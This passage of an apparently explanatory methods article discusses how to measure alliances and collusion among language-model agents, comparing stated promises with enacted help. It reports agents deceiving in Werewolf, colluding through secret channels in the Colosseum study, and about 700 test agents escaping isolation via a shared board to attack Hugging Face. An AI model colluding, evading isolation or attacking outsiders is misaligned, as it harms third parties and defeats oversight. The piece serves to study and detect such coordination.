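| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53.7% / 70.8% | 64.4% / 38.1% | 90.5% / 34.3% |

The plan predicted the model's action better than the announcement did in eight of the nine cases. Some of these eight are weak evidence that plans are informative, because GPT-5.2 always orders the expensive dish and an observer could predict that without reading its plans. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where its plan was right only slightly more than half the time and its announcement was the better predictor.

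*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that private text contains information that public text doesn't. The researchers used Werewolf, a game in which a village tries to identify the werewolves hidden among its members. In some games, they told one player to care only about its own survival or to help the other side. When they grouped the players' private reasoning by similarity, the groups largely matched the players' objectives. Public statements revealed much less about those objectives.

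The players' private reasoning may partly repeat the objective in their prompt, but their behaviour changed too. When Qwen 3.5 played the doctor, who can protect one player each night, it protected itself 5.7% of the time with its normal objective and 38% when told to care only about surviving.

To test more directly whether a plan affects what an agent does, a researcher could stop a round after the announcements and replay the final choice with the original plan, with no plan, and with a plan rewritten to match the announcement. If the agent follows its announcement more often after reading the rewritten plan, the plan influences its choice. If it departs from its announcement equally often in all three versions, the plan may still predict the action without influencing it.

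## Choosing which measure counts as evidence

Different claims about an alliance need different evidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Usual false positive | Usual false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"They say they are allied"** | Each agent names the other as an ally or commits to helping it, and human readers agree | Vague courtesy, or an agent repeating somebody else's pact | Pacts in unusual wording, or on a channel nobody searched |
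| **"Their words predict their acts"** | Over several games, the agent takes the promised action more often after a promise than without one | Agents promise what they were going to do anyway | Too few rounds to detect a real effect, or failed attempts to keep a promise |
| **"They favour each other"** | Each agent helps the other more than it helps a third agent or a stranger, given the same chances | Each agent helps whoever holds that position in the game | Allies that help by staying away, or never get a chance to help |
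| **"They respond to each other"** | One agent's behaviour changes when the researcher changes the other's move or message | The agents share a prompt, an input or a training history | Allies that help each other every round, whatever happens |
| **"They intend to"** | The agent writes a private plan before it acts, and acts differently when the researcher changes the plan | The agent writes a plan that plays no part in its choice | The agent never writes its plan down |

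Most of these false positives arise when a researcher accepts less than the minimum evidence. Researchers can use measurements of hidden states to choose which pairs to examine, but these measurements don't yet replace any of that evidence.

### Two pairs over forty rounds

Suppose A, B, C and D play a new game of 40 rounds, with one move each per round. A promises to help B in 20 rounds and does so in 10 of them. In the other 20, A promises nothing and helps B in 9. C never promises anything but helps D in 30 rounds. The researcher then runs another 40 rounds with a stranger in D's place, and C helps the stranger in 12.

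Counting promises would identify A and B as the allies, because A made 20 promises and C made none. A kept 50% of its promises, but that rate means little until we subtract how often A helps without a promise. For C, we compare how often it helps B with how often it helps the stranger.

| | Helped | Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A towards B, after a promise | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 without a promise | 0.05 | ±0.31 |
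| C towards D | 30 of 40 | 12 of 40 towards a stranger | 0.45 | ±0.20 |

The intervals come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

C and D are the more likely allies by this enacted measure, because C helps D far more often than it helps the stranger (interval 0.25 to 0.65).

A's promises may still affect whether it helps. The interval for A runs from −0.26 to 0.36, so a promise might have no effect, raise A's chance of helping from 45% to as much as 81%, or lower it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard calculation of how much data such a comparison needs. By that calculation, the researcher would need about 93 rounds with a promise and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 65%, even if every round were independent.

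A precise estimate of zero wouldn't settle whether A and B are allies either. A helped B in 19 of 40 rounds overall. If it would help a stranger in only 4 of 40, it favours B, even though its promises don't make it more likely to help. The researcher has run the stranger test on C but not on A.

C's result also covers only one direction, so to show that C and D favour each other, she would have to replace C with a stranger and see whether D's help falls too. Replacing D with a copy of its model that has no history would test whether C responds to how D has treated it, whereas replacing D with a different model might also reveal a preference for agents that write like D.

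*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals of this kind for samples of fewer than a few hundred data points. Here the choice of formula makes little difference. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives −0.24 to 0.33 for A and 0.23 to 0.61 for C. The assumption that rounds are independent matters much more.

### Broken promises need a baseline

The nine models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* broke 56.6% of their announcements, compared with the roughly 67% expected from agents that ignored them. The experimenters assigned the announcements, covering every possible combination, so an agent that ignored its own would break about half of them in games with two options and about five-sixths in games with six. The study used three games of each kind, which gives the average of roughly 67%. The models' lower rate suggests that announcing an action made them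 somewhat more likely to take it.

In a two-option game where both announcements come up equally often, the correction is simple. If an agent breaks a share $b$ of its announcements, announcing an action changes its chance of taking that action by

$$1 - 2b$$

An agent that breaks 5% of its announcements has an effect of 0.90, and one that breaks half has an effect of zero. One that breaks 95% has an effect of −0.90, so a listener can predict it as accurately as the first agent by expecting the opposite of what it announces.

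This calculation doesn't work for the Llama agents that Shi and colleagues tested in the Diner's Dilemma. The agents nearly always announced the expensive dish, so there are hardly any rounds with the other announcement for comparison. When an agent makes the same promise every round, the researcher can only get a baseline by replaying a round with the promise deleted.

Baselines also depend on the prompt. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their Diplomacy instructions to make models play more aggressively, the share of Mistral Small's orders that told a unit to stay put fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Because a unit that stays put doesn't invade anyone, the model would have kept many promises of peace under the original prompt without trying. A baseline measured under one prompt therefore shouldn't be used to judge promises made under another.

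### Why rounds within one game are not independent

Agents remember earlier rounds and react to them. If B lets A down in round 5, A may refuse to help for the next ten rounds, and those ten refusals largely reflect a single event. In Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% in the first round to at least 33% by the fifth.

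*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard formula for how much such dependence inflates the variance of an average:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

$n$ is the number of rounds per game, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two rounds of the same game. With 40 rounds and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 4.9, so the game contains about as much information as eight independent rounds. The interval for C and D grows by a factor of √4.9, from ±0.20 to ±0.43, and only just excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.15, it would include zero.

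The researcher can't estimate this correlation properly from one game with D and one with the stranger, because chance events in the first few moves might have made C generous in one game and wary in the other. Longer games wouldn't help much. If the correlation stays at 0.1 however far apart two rounds are, even an endless game contains no more information than ten independent rounds. Twenty games of 40 rounds with each partner would contain as much information as about 163 independent rounds per partner.

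A's interval has a slightly different problem. Its rounds with and without a promise come from the same game, so anything that makes A generous throughout affects both and cancels out of the difference. But if A made all its promises in the first 20 rounds, while everyone was still friendly, the comparison would mix the effect of promising with the effect of time.

A better method is to treat each game as one unit. *evalci* draws whole groups of related observations at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result after each round of sampling. If each game is a group, the middle 95% of these results gives the interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes another such correction, the clustered standard error, as a "sliding scale" because it ranges from counting a group as one observation when its members are perfectly correlated to counting each member separately when they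 are uncorrelated.

These corrections need a fair number of games. *GYROval* puts the conventional minimum for clustered standard errors at about 50 groups. In comparisons of 11 to 20 models, where each model is a group, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time. A study with 11 to 20 games would probably have a similar problem. Shi and colleagues' 1,000 announcements per model and game come from 20 games, so it helps that they report how much results vary between games.

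### Agents that act alike without responding to each other

Language-model agents have so much in common that similar behaviour is weak evidence of contact between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The models come from three competing companies, but the paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as explanations. It also notes signs that the models had already seen some of the answers. If these models traded on their forecasts, they could make similar trades without any contact, much like two traders who follow the same index.

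An analyst might try to remove such effects by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, but the result depends on how she defines chance. Suppose two agents each help in 90% of rounds when food is plentiful and 10% when it is scarce, and each condition covers half of the rounds. Both help half the time overall, so independent agents with those averages would match in 50% of rounds, but these two match in 82%. If the analyst instead calculates chance separately for plentiful and scarce rounds, she also expects 82%, so the agents agree no more than chance predicts.

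*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about test questions, where models agree partly because some questions are easy and others are hard. It adds that researchers often have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. Doing the same in a game would be risky. An analyst who defined a "hard" round as one in which few agents helped might attribute the lack of help to difficulty when a coalition had withheld it.

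Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used shuffled records as a baseline. In his main experiments, each agent in a group of ten proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't send messages, see each other's guesses, or find out the group's size. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten made the same correction, the group would overshoot, so they had to adjust by different amounts.

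Riedl compared the real records with two kinds of shuffled records. The first mixed up which agent made which guess, to test whether particular agents had stable roles. The second shifted the agents' records in time relative to each other, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke any alignment between agents. If the real records show no more dependence between agents than the shifted ones, the agents' separate habits can explain that dependence. He also combined results across independently run groups instead of treating every guess as a separate observation.

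With plain instructions, the agents' adjustments were not well coordinated. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what others might do, the agents took on stable, complementary roles. They adjusted to each other through the shared feedback, but they weren't a coalition, since there was no outsider to treat worse.

### Should actions or statements count for more?

People who prefer to measure actions can point out that C gives up a move or some food each time it helps D, while A gives up nothing by making a promise. Actions also change the outcome, and outsiders usually suffer only when an agent acts against them. Faking an alliance through actions also uses up resources, because an agent that feeds its supposed ally for 30 rounds has to give it real food.

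Some helpful actions require little sacrifice, however. An army with nothing else to do gives up nothing by supporting its neighbour. A researcher who relies on actions should therefore record what the agent gave up to help, and treat help that was also the agent's best move for itself as weak evidence of an alliance.

Statements can reveal a coalition earlier than actions can. Someone supervising a group of agents may want to know about a harmful coalition before it acts, and waiting to observe 30 rounds of one-sided help would take too long. Statements can also name the partners. If C and D both attack A, they may be allies or separate enemies of A, and a message between them could show which.

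Statements influence other agents, too. Suppose A tells C that B will defend A, and C calls off an attack. B never has to do anything, so the record contains no act of help, even though the alliance prevented the attack. A researcher who counted only acts of support would miss an alliance that deterred every attack. To detect it, the researcher would have to replay the game without A's announcement and see whether C attacks.

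Whether two agents favour each other should ultimately be judged by their actions, because an announcement that changes nobody's behaviour, including that of its listeners, doesn't help or harm anyone. For early warning, it makes more sense to start with the messages and accept some false alarms.

Statements also help in deciding which pairs to test. A seven-player game has 42 ways for one agent to favour another. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average, even if nobody favoured anyone. A researcher who names the suspected pairs from their messages, before looking at their moves, has fewer tests to run. If she tests every pair, *evalci* offers standard corrections that cover all the comparisons, including those she might otherwise leave out of the paper.

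### When the disagreement is the finding

If statements and actions differ, the researcher should first rule out ordinary explanations. The program that extracts promises may have made errors, the agents may have had no chance to act, or there may be too little data, as there is for A and B. She should also check that both measures cover the same agents, the same period and the same kind of action. If statements and actions still differ, comparing them shows something about the agents that neither measure would show alone.

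Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, designed their experiments around this comparison. Their agents work together on tasks such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients. A language model judges whether the agents' messages are collusive, while a separate score measures whether their actions are. If $F$ is the group's score on its intended task, a coalition $S$ counts as collusive by at least $\Delta$ if

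$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde x_S, \bar x_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

Here $x^*$ is the group's choices in normal operation, $\tilde x_S$ is the coalition's choices, and $\bar x_{-S}$ is a fixed baseline for everyone else. If the group normally scores 100 and the coalition's choices reduce the score to 80, the shortfall is 20.

Two incompetent agents could cause the same shortfall without any plan, so researchers need to read the agents' messages alongside this score. Messages alone are also insufficient, because Nakamura and colleagues found that agents who planned in text to collude often chose actions that weren't collusive, which they call "collusion on paper". They also found collusion in actions that the messages did not reveal.

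Agents may plan to collude but not carry out the plan because they coordinate badly, because no collusive action is feasible, or because safeguards stop them. If the cause was poor coordination, agents using a better model may succeed. If a safeguard stopped them, the failure is evidence that the safeguard works. Reporting only the action score would miss the attempt, while reporting only the judge's score would overstate the damage.

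Nakamura and colleagues also gave pairs of agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and report that most of the models they tested showed a tendency to collude. In one printed message from this channel, an agent says which task it will take, suggests one for its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The paper describes the message's language as benign. Private communication alone therefore doesn't show that two agents have turned against the rest of the group.

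The Diner's Dilemma shows a different kind of mismatch. Llama cooperates by ordering the cheap dish, but its partners can't predict this from its announcements.

### What the counts from the Hugging Face incident measure

In July 2026, many AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but many found a way to communicate through a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files on the board and about 700 joined the attack, but neither figure measures the size of an alliance.

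The figure of 1,200 closely matches a text search for the board's name in the agents' transcripts, which found 1,074 transcripts from an internal OpenAI model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a count of agents that had contact with the board, so an agent that asked a single question counts the same as one that posted for days. The search captured nearly all of the traffic, since METR could link about 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in its collection.

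An agent can ask or answer a question on a board without committing to favour anyone, so posting isn't in itself a stated alliance. METR used text patterns to sort the messages and files from the main period. Of those it could categorize, about half shared information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and 5% were for coordination. METR had no category for pledges, and about 75,000 further entries remained uncategorized. Counting stated alliances would require searching for commitments between identifiable agents and recording the wording and recipient of each.

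The figure of 700 is closer to an enacted measure. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and labelled cases where an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack. METR warns that the AI agents it used for analysis were often unreliable, and GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Even if every label is right, the figure counts participation in the same attack, not whether an agent helped one agent over another. About 90% of the transcripts in the text search came from one model, so shared training could explain some of the similarity in the agents' behaviour.

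Of the 1,200 agents in METR's analysis, 700 (58%) took part in the attack. This isn't a promise-keeping rate, because the 1,200 are not agents that had promised to attack. It also doesn't measure the board's influence, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the analysis includes only those that used the board. Estimating the board's effect would require the attack rate among similar agents that never found it. An attack by 700 agents is serious whether or not they were allies, but we can't tell from these two counts that they favoured each other.

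### What a study should report

Other researchers can recompute both measures only if a study publishes its counts and the records behind them. A rate such as "50% of promises kept" is not enough. For each game, a study should report:

- every message, with its sender, recipients and timing, and every private plan, with a note of whether the agent saw it again before acting;
- every move, with the options available, the payoffs to all agents, and whom the agent could have helped or harmed;
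- every promise it counted, with the recipient, the promised action, any conditions and the deadline, along with the extraction method and a hand-checked sample;
- for each agent and each possible recipient, the number of promises made and kept, the number of comparable chances without a promise, and how often the agent took the same action in those;
- the results of any replays or partner swaps, with the number of separate games and starting positions;
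- the full prompts, model versions and settings.

The record of moves should also show which moves the agents chose and which the program filled in. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy program, a model that doesn't answer within 30 seconds, or gives an invalid answer, gets another chance. If that fails, the program makes the unit hold or sends no message. When no unit crosses a border, the cause could therefore be a kept promise or a series of technical failures, and an agent that sent no message might have been trying to propose a pact.

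Studies should publish individual answers as well as summaries. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* asked each model the same question five times and used the most common answer. In a two-option game, a model that broke its announcement in two of the five samples would count as having kept it. The study reports the separate samples in an appendix, so readers can check how often this happened.

Raw records also let readers deal with ambiguous definitions. Suppose an agent in Shi and colleagues' fishing game plans to take no fish, announces two and then takes five. Their formula counts this as a planned break, because the announcement differs from both the plan and the action. Their written definition counts it as unplanned, because the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, but they can differ in the three games with six options.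 With the plan, announcement and action for every round, readers can calculate the rate under either rule.
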